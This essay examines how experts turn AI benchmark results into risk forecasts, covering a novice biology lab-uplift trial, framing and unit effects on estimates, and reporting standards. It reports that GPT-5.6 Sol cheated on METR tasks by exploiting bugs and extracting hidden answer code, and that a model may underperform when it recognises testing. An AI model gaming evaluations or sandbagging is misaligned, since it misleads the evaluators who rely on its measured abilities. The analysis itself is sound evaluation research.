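When the institute published the study, TIME reported that recent developments in AI could mean human-caused pandemics were "five times more likely than they were just a year ago". The reasoning was that experts had put the risk at 1.5% if a model matched the virologists, and a model now had. TIME's newsletter *In the Loop* reworded the condition as AI being able to provide "human-level virology advice". That wording assumes that a model that matches virologists on the test can also give such advice, which the experts were supposed to judge.

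The reasoning has some basis in the rules of probability. Someone who learns only that a condition holds should adopt the forecast they gave for that condition. TIME also warned readers that forecasts of very rare events are unreliable.

But the respondents would also have learned that they had been wrong about AI by five years or more. The expert in the earlier example thought that a model would almost never match the virologists if progress was slow. On finding that one had done so by April 2025, that expert could conclude that progress is fast. Or the expert could conclude that the test was easier for language models than expected, in which case passing it is weaker evidence about everything else. Once the result is certain, the overall forecast and the conditional one must be equal, but they needn't equal the higher of the two original forecasts.

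Comparing the risk with "a year ago" is a separate mistake, because the 0.3% was the experts' forecast for 2028, based on an outdated view of AI, and not a measurement of the danger in 2024. Public models had been outperforming individual virologists on the test for months before anyone published the scores. If that ability made the world more dangerous, part of the increase had already happened when the experts gave their 0.3% forecast.

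A later survey by the same institute also counts against the claim. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 superforecasters and experts in connection with a laboratory trial. This was several months after o3 had matched the virologists. Before the respondents learned the trial's results, their median forecast for a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 was again 0.3%, and three-quarters of them gave 1% or less. The question was slightly broader than in the earlier survey, since an outbreak with $1 trillion in damages also counted. If the VCT result had moved expert opinion to 1.5%, these forecasts should have been much higher.

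They were a different sample, though, and some of them may not have heard of the VCT result. The direct test would be to ask the original respondents again, which the institute told TIME it planned to do. It would help to ask them first whether they know about the result and what they think it shows.

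## Do experts foresee how far benchmark performance carries over to real conditions?

In the summer of 2025, researchers tested whether language models that do well on biology questions also help people in a laboratory. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 experts and superforecasters to predict the outcome, so this is a rare case in which such predictions can be compared with what happened.

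### The laboratory trial

For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and randomly divided them into two groups. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including o3, without the usual safety filters. Everyone worked alone for eight weeks on tasks that resemble the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence, with goals but no instructions. The scientists who assessed the samples didn't know which group each came from.

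The three core tasks were growing cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus of a type that can't reproduce on its own. Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed all three, compared with five of the 76 who had only the internet (6.6%).

This comparison is weak because only nine people succeeded across both groups. Two more successes among the people with models would have put their group ahead. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have cut the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubled it. Hong and colleagues chose the size of the trial on the assumption that 18.8% would succeed without models and 40.4% with them. Because they overestimated success, the trial had too few participants to detect a moderate effect.

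The separate tasks give a little more information. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by the nonprofit that ran the trial, gives these success rates:

| Task | Internet only | Internet and models |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 78% | 82% |
| Growing cells (core) | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 18% | 16% |
| Producing a virus (core) | 12% | 18% |
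| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% |

None of these differences was statistically significant across all participants, though the difference for growing cells came close. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. People with models also got further at 21 of the 22 tracked steps. A modest benefit is therefore more likely than none, but the trial can't establish its size.

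Multiplying the table's three core success rates gives about 1% without models and 2% with them, far below the shares of participants who actually finished. The same people must have tended to succeed at each step, partly because they had to grow cells before they could try to produce a virus. An attack model that multiplies average success rates, without making each one conditional on the steps before it, will have the same error.

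### Where the help was lost

The models' test results had suggested a much larger benefit than the trial found. The model o3 outperformed 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, notes Luca Righetti, a senior author of the trial, in a post for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. Novices can also benefit greatly from models when the work stays on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87).

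Laboratory work needs manual skill, which text may not teach well. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. But growing cells, which people usually learn from a mentor, was easier for novices than the researchers had expected. Assembling DNA was harder, and the models often recommended the wrong sequences and materials for it. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) reviewed the participants' conversations with the models and found frequent incorrect advice. They conclude that a lack of hands-on know-how wasn't the only barrier.

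The participants may also have used the models badly. Experts write benchmark questions in technical language and include the relevant details, whereas a novice may not know what to ask or notice that an answer is wrong. Two-fifths of the participants with access to the models never uploaded an image. However, heavier use alone might not have helped, since those who used the models more were not clearly more successful at growing cells.

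The gap may extend beyond novices. Hall writes in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT found that researchers use AI a great deal but that it helps them less in the laboratory.

Other evidence is more favourable to transfer. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that, in work by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), models made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for recovering a virus. AISI also reported that novices can succeed at hard laboratory tasks. The fivefold figure doesn't contradict the trial, because it measures writing a feasible plan rather than carrying it out. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) similarly distinguishes the large uplift models give in information from their uplift across the whole process,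 which is low and uncertain. An expert who hears only that "AI gives novices a fivefold uplift" could easily assume the figure applies to carrying out the plan.

### What the forecasters expected

Parry and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists before the results were known. These are their median forecasts for the share of novices who would complete all three core tasks:

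| | Internet only | Internet and models | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.33 |
| Superforecasters | 8.2% | 16.2% | 1.98 |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.25 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the other two groups. If the 27% forecast had been right, about 21 of the 77 people with models would have finished, instead of four.

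The superforecasters were the most accurate and the virologists the least, but the evidence that the groups really differ is too weak to justify replacing virologists with superforecasters. In the forecasts for novices with models, comparing virologists with everyone else gave a p-value of 0.065, meaning that a gap at least that large would arise about 6 or 7 times in 100 if the groups did not really differ. The p-values for the other comparisons ranged from 0.179 to 0.727. When Parry and colleagues repeatedly resampled the forecasts, the groups kept the same order in more than 75% of cases.

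The virologists may have misjudged how well novices would do without AI more than they misjudged how much AI would help. They expected novices to do very well without AI, but they expected a smaller proportional benefit from AI than the superforecasters did. The ratio of their medians in the two columns is 1.33, almost the same as the 1.32 that Hong and colleagues estimated for the core sequence in their later analysis. That estimate is very uncertain, though, and a ratio of two medians isn't necessarily the ratio that a typical virologist had in mind.

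How much of the whole group's 22-point error came from the baseline also depends on how the forecasters expected models to help. Suppose they had known that 6.6% would succeed with the internet alone. If they still expected models to multiply the success rate by 2.25, they would have predicted about 15% for the group with models, and more than half of the error would come from the baseline. If they instead expected models to add 15 points whatever the baseline, they would have predicted about 22%, and most of the error would come from their view of AI.

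The trial also cannot rule out the ratio of 2.25 that the forecasters expected, because it lies inside the confidence interval. The forecasters were clearly wrong about how many novices with models would finish. They probably also overestimated how much the models would help, but the evidence for that is weaker.

### How the result changed their estimates of risk

Three months after the first survey, 65 of the forecasters answered again, now knowing the result. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the probability of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. A change of this size deserves little weight, because the post by Parry and colleagues gives the original median for all 77 people as 0.3% in the main text but appears to give it as 0.2% in a footnote.

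The forecasters lowered their estimates of novices' abilities considerably more than their estimates of outbreak risk. This makes sense because novices are only one possible source of an outbreak. The outbreak question also covered accidental leaks, which might come from a well-run laboratory with trained staff, and it concerned 2028, when better models will be available. No comparison group answered twice without learning the result, so some forecasters may have changed their estimates for unrelated reasons.

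Parry and colleagues also asked about a future trial in which 25% of novices succeeded with models and 5% without. Given that fivefold uplift, the median risk rose from 0.3% to 0.7%, or roughly double. If *s* is the share of the present risk that grows in proportion to novices' success, and *k* is the multiple by which their success grows, then

new risk / old risk = (1 − s) + s × k

With k = 5, a rise from 0.3% to 0.7% implies that s is about a third. The forecasters also considered a trial in which 50% of participants succeeded, and their median estimate was 1.3%. With k = 10, that implies that s is about 37%. Both estimates are consistent with a belief that a little over a third of the risk depends on what novices can do. But the forecasters may have reasoned quite differently, for instance by assuming that a model this helpful to novices would also help trained biologists.

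Their forecasts were much closer together in the second survey. Some of this agreement may reflect learning, because forecasters who had disagreed about novices' abilities now had the same measurement. But they had also seen each other's forecasts, and people often move towards a group's answer. In the first survey, a quarter of the forecasters had put the risk at 0.005% or less. A disappointing result for AI gave them little reason to raise their estimates, but seeing a group median of 0.3% might have led them to do so. An organiser could separate the two influences by showing some forecasters only the result and others only the group's forecasts.

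### The earlier survey's fivefold rise

The median estimate before the trial result was 0.3%, far below the 1.5% that experts gave in the institute's earlier survey. The earlier estimate was conditional on a model matching top virologists, which o3 had since done. The second survey defined an outbreak more broadly, which should have raised the estimates, so the definition can't explain why they were lower. The difference in sample might explain it, since superforecasters made up almost two-fifths of the second group, but the superforecasters in the first survey had answered much as the experts did.

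In the two surveys, the hypothetical test result also raised experts' risk estimates more than the hypothetical laboratory result did, although one would expect the laboratory result to be stronger evidence of danger. Matching virologists on a test raised the first group's median estimate fivefold, while a fivefold uplift in a real laboratory a little more than doubled the second group's.

The first group may have taken the test result mainly as a sign of fast progress. The second group answered after models had already passed the test, so their 0.3% may have reflected whatever they had learned from it. But the contrast could also have arisen because the first group gave an impressive score too much weight. Only a survey that asked the same people about both conditions could distinguish these explanations.

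### When scores are too low

Test results can also lead experts to underestimate AI. In its standard cybersecurity tests, AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. This keeps results comparable across models, but AISI acknowledges in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) that the limit understates what the models can do. Without the limit, the models succeed so often that the tests can no longer measure how long a task they can handle.

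AISI also runs *cyber ranges*, which are simulated networks that a model must attack over many steps. It allows models up to 100 million tokens on these ranges and expects that performance would still improve with more. A newer version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network in 6 of 10 attempts, and a second range that no model had solved before in 3 of 10. Both versions have the same name, so an expert who had seen only the previous version's results would have had outdated information about the model.

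These results can overstate what an attacker would achieve against a real company, because the simulated networks have no active defences and the model starts with access to them. The token limit has the opposite effect. Such abilities are not confined to simulations, since OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed in 2026 that models had got into real organisations' systems during testing.

A model may also do worse because it recognises that it is being tested. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* raises this as a possible explanation for a dip in Claude Opus 4.6's result in an uplift trial.

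The laboratory trial could have understated the models' value too. In his METR post, Righetti notes that many participants may have been slow to learn how to use AI, and that other developers can take months to build tools that make a new model more useful. But the researchers also gave participants a fully equipped laboratory and simplified some of the work, and a real attacker couldn't count on either. He concludes that nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate real-world effects.

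The models have also improved. Rodriguez and colleagues show that a 2026 model recommended the right DNA fragments where a 2025 model had recommended the wrong ones. After learning the trial's result, the forecasters predicted that only 7% of novices with models would succeed if someone repeated the trial in 2026, rising to 11% in 2030. They had expected too much of the 2025 models, but these new predictions may be too low.

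### Were benchmark scores to blame?

Righetti writes that the trial suggests a lower risk than most experts had inferred from benchmark results alone. The scores plausibly led forecasters to overestimate the models' abilities, but the survey can't show how much difference they made because nobody randomly assigned some forecasters to see the scores and others not to.

Some of the error must have a cause other than benchmark scores. The forecasters also overestimated the performance of the group that had no AI, by almost a factor of two at the median, and a model's test score has no obvious bearing on that group. They may have thought the tasks were easier than they were. The trial's designers also underestimated the difficulty, despite consulting experts and running pilot tests. Hong and colleagues also cite research in which forecasters tended to overestimate treatment effects in social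 science, where AI benchmarks played no part.

The participants' opinions suggest that people can overrate AI without looking at a benchmark score. Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with access to models came to think the models were less helpful, while those without access became more convinced that models would have helped. Those without access were struggling with difficult work and may have overestimated the help they couldn't have.

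A repeat of the trial could include the comparison that the Cybench pilot lacked. Half of a new group of forecasters would see the models' benchmark results, and the other half would see only a general description of the models. If the scores inflate expectations of AI, the first half should give higher forecasts than the second half for the novices with models, but about the same forecasts for the novices without them. The trial's result would show which half was more accurate.

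## How do wording and units change what a result conveys?

An organiser who shows experts a benchmark result has to decide how to express it. Experts' estimates ought to differ if one wording gives them more information than another. If two wordings give the same information and the estimates still differ, the cause is a framing effect.

### One result in five forms

In an invented test, a model gets ten attempts at each of 50 security puzzles. It solves 30 of them at least once. The hardest of the 30 took the fastest human team six hours, and the model solved it on one attempt out of ten. On puzzles that take a professional about 90 minutes, the model succeeds half the time. Forty professionals tried the same puzzles, and 36 of them solved fewer than the model did. The developer's previous model solved 20. An organiser could truthfully tell the experts any of these things:

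| Form | Wording | What it makes prominent | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks | "Solves 60% of the benchmark" | Breadth | How hard the puzzles were, and how often each attempt worked |
| Hardest task | "Solved a puzzle that took the best team six hours" | Peak ability | Nine failures on that puzzle, and any on easier ones |
| Human working time | "Does 90-minute tasks half the time" | How much human work it might replace | What skills the work needs, and how long the model takes |
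| Rank | "Outperforms 90% of professionals" | Comparison with people | Who the professionals were, and how far behind they finished |
| Change | "Solves 50% more than the last model" | Speed of progress | Whether either model is any use |

A change in score allows the most choice of wording. If a model goes from solving 20 of 50 puzzles to solving 30, the result can be reported as a rise of 20 percentage points, a 50% improvement, or a one-third drop in failures. A model that went from 2 puzzles to 3 would also have improved by 50%, but it would still fail almost all of them.

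A rank depends on who took the test and how. If the professionals had a single afternoon for all 50 puzzles, many may have run out of time. The same model might rank in the bottom half among winners of security competitions.

For the question about malware, the hardest task solved has one clear advantage over the share of tasks solved, because it gives experts a puzzle they can examine. The Cybench panel could discuss whether the tricks in "Unbreakable" would help disguise malware, whereas a panel that heard only "60%" would have had nothing comparable to discuss. But with this measure, a single lucky success can make a model look much stronger than it usually is.

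### When the score and the answer are both percentages

Anchors had less effect in the earlier experiments when they came from a different dimension, which suggests that a percentage score is especially likely to sway an estimate that is also a percentage. But those experiments compared quantities with different units, such as metres and kilograms. A benchmark score and an attack's chance of success are both percentages but measure different things, and the experiments don't show whether sharing a unit is enough to produce the stronger effect.

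Reporting a rank instead of a score can also shift experts' estimates. On the Virology Capabilities Test, o3 scored 43.8% and outperformed 94% of virologists in their own specialties. These figures describe the same performance but are about 50 points apart. If 30% of that gap carried over into experts' estimates (an anchoring index of 0.3), those who saw the rank would answer about 15 points higher than those who saw the score. Some of that difference could be justified, because the rank also shows how hard the questions were for people. To compare the two formats fairly, an organiser would therefore have to give both groups the virologists' results.

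The organiser could also write "30 of 50 puzzles" instead of "60%". The count adds the size of the benchmark and removes the percent sign, though experts may work out the percentage themselves.

### "Solved once" and "solves reliably"

Two wordings carry the same information if a careful reader who has only one of them can work out the other. This is true of "solved 30 of 50" and "failed 20 of 50", but not of "solved at least once" and "solves reliably". Suppose the invented model solves only 18 of the 50 puzzles at least nine times in ten. Its score could then be 60% or 36%, depending on what counts as solving, and experts who gave the same estimate for both would be ignoring an important difference.

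The difference matters most for the hardest puzzle, which the model solved once in ten attempts. If its chance is 10% each time and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in ten is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

Criminals have roughly that chance if they can retry unnoticed and can tell when an attempt has worked, but only a 10% chance if their first failure sets off an alarm. An expert who hears that the model "can solve" the puzzle might reasonably imagine either situation. Murray and colleagues' definition requires success more than nine times in ten, so this puzzle would not count as solved.

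### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

Real evaluations can also produce several defensible figures for one model. In June, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and estimated its *50% time horizon*, the length of task it completes half the time. Task length is measured by how long a person would need. As eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out, the time horizon is not how long the model can keep running.

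METR detected more cheating from this model than from any other public model it had tested with the same basic set-up. By cheating it means exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, for instance, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The estimate depended heavily on what the evaluators did with such attempts:

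| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (the standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Suppose a model makes ten attempts at a long task and has four honest successes, three honest failures and three cheats. Its success rate is 40% if evaluators count the cheats as failures (the standard method), 57% if they discard them (4/7), and 70% if they count them as successes. The task is therefore too hard for the model by the standard method but within its reach by the other two.

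These figures carry different information, so experts who saw different ones should give different estimates. It is less clear which figure suits a question about cybercrime. One reason not to count every cheat as a failure is that criminals don't have to follow the rules of a test, and finding hidden source code is a kind of hacking. But a company's network contains no answer key, so passing a long task by finding one doesn't show that a model could do the task without it. An expert would learn more from a description of the cheating than from any of the three numbers.

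METR doesn't consider any of them a robust measurement. The upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work, so an organiser who showed a panel only "71 hours" would make the estimate look far more precise than it is. According to The Decoder, only five of the 228 tasks in the suite are meant to take 16 hours or more, which leaves little data for estimates in that range.

Changing the units adds no information. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes 270 hours as nearly seven full-time work weeks. At 40 hours a week the two amounts are equal, so if "seven weeks" alarmed a panel more than "270 hours", that would be a framing effect. But the panel has to know that these are working weeks, because 270 hours is just over 11 days of calendar time.

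The required success rate also makes a large difference to the time horizon reported. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives the longest horizon at 80% success as 1.5 hours in April 2026. According to Transformer, Claude Opus 4.6, which was already available, roughly matched GPT-5.6 Sol's 11.3 hours at 50% success. The best models that spring could therefore have been described as able to "do a day's work" or to "reliably do an hour and a half's work".

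### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark consists of unfamiliar turn-based games that a model must work out without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two headline scores for OpenAI's model, 62.7% and 99.9%. Each score comes from a different *harness*, the software that connects a model to a test.

In the Standard harness, every company's model gets the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter harness uses features OpenAI designed for its own model. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work. The different amounts of reasoning used in the two headline runs explain little of the gap between their scores. With reasoning at the maximum setting in both, the model scored 62.7% in the Standard harness and 98.6%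 in the Provider Adapter. With reasoning turned off, it still scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter.

ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models under the same conditions, and the Provider Adapter to show what a model can do with its maker's own tools. An expert judging what a model could do for a criminal gang has some reason to prefer the higher score, because the gang would presumably use whichever set-up worked best. An expert judging how quickly AI has improved needs two scores from the same harness.

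TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that a comparison of Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% spread widely, including in TNW's own coverage. The two scores came from different harnesses. Astra scored 62.7% on the Standard harness, which produced the 7.8%, so the like-for-like gain was 55 percentage points, not 92.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already shown that the older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored three times as high with retained reasoning and condensed conversations. If the same tripling applied to the 7.8%, Sol would have scored about 23% with those settings. A statement about change is especially easy to get wrong in this way, because it depends on two measurements and a reader usually sees only the difference.

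The comparison with people is just as sensitive to wording. Humans can solve all the games, so a score of 62.7% makes Astra look well behind. That score isn't simply the share of games Astra completed, because it also depends on how many actions a player uses. With the Provider Adapter, Astra needed fewer actions than the typical person on 96% of levels, which makes it look well ahead. An expert who hears "better than humans" might imagine skilled puzzle-solvers, but ARC Prize based that comparison on about 500 members of the public and, for each level, counted only the players who finished.

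### Asking for a year or a probability

Experts' answers also depend on the form the organiser asks for. The clearest evidence comes from large surveys by AI Impacts, a research group that studies expectations about AI. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. One question was when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A random half of the researchers gave the number of years until the chance of this reached 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half gave the chance that it would happen within 10, 20 and 40 years.

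Both groups were describing the same kind of curve, with time on one axis and probability on the other, so their answers should have matched on average. They did not. From the fitted curves, the point at which the chance reached 50% was 17 years away for those who named years, and 34 years away for those who gave probabilities. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reports the raw medians:

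| Given a probability, name the years | Given the years, name a probability |
|---|---|
| 10%: 5 years | 10 years: 10% |
| 50%: 20 years | 20 years: 30% |
| 90%: 50 years | 40 years: 50% |

For the same date, 20 years away, the typical researcher gave a 50% chance in one format and 30% in the other. This difference is a true framing effect. Grace and colleagues don't know which format is more accurate, so they weighted both equally. The numbers in the question may partly explain the difference. Someone who must name a year for a 90% chance can't easily answer "probably never", while someone who sees a list ending at 40 years may take that as a natural limit.

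Benchmark studies face the same choice. The Cybench pilot fixed the task and asked for the gang's chance of success. It could have fixed the chance at 50% and asked how hard a task the model would have to solve. On a straight line through the panel's mean answers for the two hardest tasks, the chance reaches 50% at a first solve time of about 260 minutes. If experts who answered the reversed question said 120 minutes, the pilot's estimates would depend partly on the question's format. *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts* (Zhu, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) used a design that could test this, in which 1,147 participants answered the same forecasting questions in both formats, several surveys apart.

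Forecasts of the same benchmark can look inconsistent when one question asks for a value and another asks for a date. The Forecasting Research Institute asked how long METR's 80% horizon would be at the end of 2026, and the medians were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. It also asked when the horizon would reach eight hours, and the medians were 2030, 2028 and 2037. The public's 3-hour forecast implies a doubling in a little over eight months. At that pace, the horizon would reach eight hours at about the end of 2027, ten years before the public's median date. People may have expected progress to slow sharply, or they may have answered the two questions separately without checking that their answers were consistent.

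An even larger gap in the AI Impacts survey is harder to interpret. Researchers put a 50% chance on machines being able to do all *tasks* by 2047, but all *occupations* only by 2116. Grace and colleagues found this surprising because occupations are made up of tasks. But only the tasks question included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption, and only the occupations question followed questions about particular jobs, such as surgeon. The gap may therefore be partly a framing effect and partly a response to different questions. It persisted in the next survey, which AI Impacts ran in December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports dates of 2042 for tasks and 2098 for occupations. Adamczewski finds that people have quoted the tasks date far more often than the occupations date.

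### Very small probabilities

The Forecasting Research Institute found a much larger difference when it changed how people could express a small risk. It first asked 912 college graduates for the percentage probability of human extinction by 2100. The median answer was 5%, and 2% for extinction caused by AI. In a follow-up survey, people from the same sample saw examples of low-probability events and answered in the form "1 in N". Their estimates were about six orders of magnitude lower, which is the difference between 5% and 1 in 20 million.

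Many of these people presumably felt that extinction was very unlikely but had no number in mind. 2% looks small on a scale from 0 to 100, but very large next to examples of rare events. The survey changed the examples and the answer format together, so we can't tell which mattered more. The examples may have helped people understand small probabilities, or they may have been anchors themselves.

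Experts may be less susceptible to this effect, though that is a reasonable guess rather than a measured result. An employee of the institute, commenting in a personal capacity on *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, called the size of the effect surprising but thought it had probably influenced the institute's expert forecasters less, because many of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities.

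The problem should matter little for the Cybench estimates, which mostly lie between 25% and 75%, but it could matter a great deal for the biosecurity forecasts. The experts' 0.3% is about 1 in 333, and the 1.5% they gave if a model matched top virologists is about 1 in 67. If they had answered in odds, next to a list of other rare disasters, both figures might have been far lower. The second might still have been five times the first, since a person who lowers one answer may lower the other by the same factor, but only a survey that used both formats could confirm that.

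### Choosing what the panel sees

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that randomly varies how an AI evaluation result is presented to experts or officials. The surveys above varied the question and the form of the answer, and most anchoring experiments used numbers unrelated to AI. Claims about how a score's format affects risk estimates are therefore inferences from other fields.

Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*, tested how well 1,202 people's interpretations agreed with a standard scheme that assigns numerical ranges to phrases about likelihood. Agreement was better with numbers, or with words and numbers together, than with words alone. A benchmark score isn't a probability of harm, but their finding is a reason not to tell a panel only that a model is "expert-level".

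The missing experiment would be simple to run with enough participants. One randomly assigned group would read that a model solved 30 of 50 puzzles, and the other would read that it failed 20 of 50, with everything else the same. A systematic difference between the groups' risk estimates would be a framing effect.

For now, an organiser can give the number of puzzles solved and the total, the success rate per attempt, and a description of some puzzles near the limit of the model's ability. If testers have several defensible figures, the panel should see all of them and the reason they differ. Adamczewski similarly recommends that forecasts give at least two points on the curve instead of a single median year. But every extra number is another possible anchor. An expert who sees 11.3 hours and 270 hours may average them to about 140, a figure that none of METR's methods produced.

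## What do experts need to know to judge whether a benchmark is relevant?

Murray and colleagues list several questions that experts in the Cybench pilot asked and the task descriptions didn't answer. The experts wanted to know how strong the company's defences are, how good an average gang is at using a language model, and how long the gang has. They also asked whether the model solves the puzzle consistently or only once, how many attempts it takes, and whether the puzzle is typical of others with the same first solve time. The researchers noticed that experts were making slightly different assumptions when they answered. The answer to any of these questions can change an estimate by more than the 5 to 10 points of uplift that the pilot reported for the models of early 2025.

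### What a missing answer can do

The pilot's baseline gave the gang a 25% chance of success but no deadline. If 25% is the chance in one week, and each further week is an independent try, then a gang with four weeks has a chance of

1 − 0.75⁴ ≈ 68%

without any AI. The deadline also affects which kind of help matters. Expert 1 thought that a model able to solve "It Has Begun" would save the gang some preparation time but wouldn't add to its skills. Saving a day is worth little to a gang with a month to spare, and a great deal to one that expects the company to find the intrusion by Friday.

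The gang's skill with language models matters just as much. Say a gang that can build good tools around the model succeeds 60% of the time, and a gang that can't succeeds 27% of the time. If every gang can do it, the answer is 60%. If only a third can, it is

1/3 × 60% + 2/3 × 27% = 38%

Two experts could therefore agree completely about the model and still differ by 22 points. Group B's argument that few people know how to use a model effectively was partly about this.

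Defences cause a different problem because they also affect the baseline. The forecasters who supplied the 25% must have had some level of security in mind. An expert who imagines a better-defended company might think the gang would succeed only 10% of the time without AI. If that expert answers 25% for the gang with AI, they mean an uplift of 15 percentage points, but anyone who subtracts the 25% baseline will report no uplift.

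Whether the puzzle is typical affects transfer. In the earlier example, two experts were almost 20 points apart because one believed in transfer and the other doubted it. Their whole disagreement could come from different views on whether the puzzle is typical.

The organiser has to specify in the scenario how much time the gang has, how skilled it is and how well the company defends itself, because experts can't learn these things from information about Cybench. In their methodology paper, Murray and colleagues build each scenario from an actor, a target and a vector (the method of attack), and recommend taking these from established lists where possible. In their ransomware study, they stated the group's size and resources and the size of the company. The disadvantage of a precise scenario is that the estimate applies only to that case, and someone still has to judge how common the case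 is.

### Construct validity and external validity

The remaining questions are about the test's construct validity and external validity. *Construct validity* is how well a test measures the ability it is supposed to measure. *External validity* is how well its result holds in other settings, such as other tasks or less tidy conditions.

A benchmark can measure performance on its own problems well without predicting performance on others. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) discusses benchmarks that reuse problems from a mathematics exam that bans calculators, so the examiners chose numbers that are easy to work with by hand. A high score may be good evidence that a model can do exam mathematics, but it doesn't predict how the model will do with larger numbers, which are harder for language models. A strict answer format causes the opposite problem. A model may give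 the right answer but lose the mark for its layout, so the score partly measures formatting.

An expert estimating the gang's chances needs both kinds of validity. "Unbreakable" may be an excellent test of getting past a Python filter and still have little to do with installing malware. Transfer here means external validity for one particular purpose. An expert can't look it up in the benchmark's documentation because the designers didn't have this gang in mind.

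Benchmark developers may not have made much of a case for construct validity. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 53% of the papers offered evidence that the benchmark was valid, and 31% compared it with a more realistic setting. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. These percentages are rough, because two reviewers assessing the same paper agreed only moderately. The sample also leaves out benchmarks that AI companies released without peer review, which could be better or worse.

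### What to tell the panel

The most detailed list of what readers need is *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard for AI developers by McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025). They consulted 23 experts from government, companies and elsewhere, then set out 28 criteria for reporting tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities. They expect that extending the standard to cybersecurity would be fairly easy. STREAM grades the reporting and not the test, so a developer can get full marks for a bad test by describing it thoroughly. This makes the standard a good starting point for an elicitation, where the experts are supposed to judge the test for themselves.

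**Sample tasks.** STREAM asks for at least one sample task with an answer, and a note on whether the task is typical. The Cybench pilot's organisers favoured tasks relevant to malware, so an expert who took the five they chose as typical of all 40 would overrate the benchmark's relevance. A task that the model failed is also worth including. Bean and colleagues recommend analysing failures to see whether they come from the ability in question or from something else. For example, a model might fail to find a security weakness, or it might find the weakness and then misread the instructions.

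When a benchmark compares a model with humans, "expert level" could refer to a professor or to a student with a relevant degree. The panel should know how many people took the test, what their qualifications were, how the testers recruited them and whether they answered the same questions as the model.

**Attempts and tools.** In STREAM's sample text, an invented model scores 47.3% with the standard set-up and 63.7% with extra software around it, more computing time and the best of five attempts. The Frontier Model Forum warns that developers' set-ups for cybersecurity puzzles aren't standardised, which makes their results hard to compare. Experts need to know the set-up to judge whether a gang of ten criminals could match it. The sample text also describes six full-time researchers working for eight weeks to get the best out of the model. The gang probably couldn't afford that, though it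 might download somebody else's tools.

If the model refused some questions, a low score may reflect its safeguards rather than its ability. A panel told to assume full access should therefore see results with safeguards off. Even these results can understate the model's ability. McCaslin and colleagues point to two tests in an OpenAI model report where the version with safeguards scored higher, possibly because the training that stops a model from refusing also makes it slightly less capable.

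Experts need to know how strongly a pass or a fail would count as evidence about a dangerous ability. STREAM asks developers to name, preferably in advance, the scores that would be strong evidence for or against it. Its example is a multiple-choice test that is much easier than real laboratory work. A score below 60%, the level of a science undergraduate, is strong evidence that the model lacks expert skill, but a higher score is only weak evidence that it has that skill. Suppose a model with the skill would pass 95% of the time and a model without it would pass 60% of the time. For an expert who starts at 0.5, a fail lowers the probability of the skill to 0.11 but a pass raises it only to 0.61, so a panel that sees only passes on easy tests learns very little.

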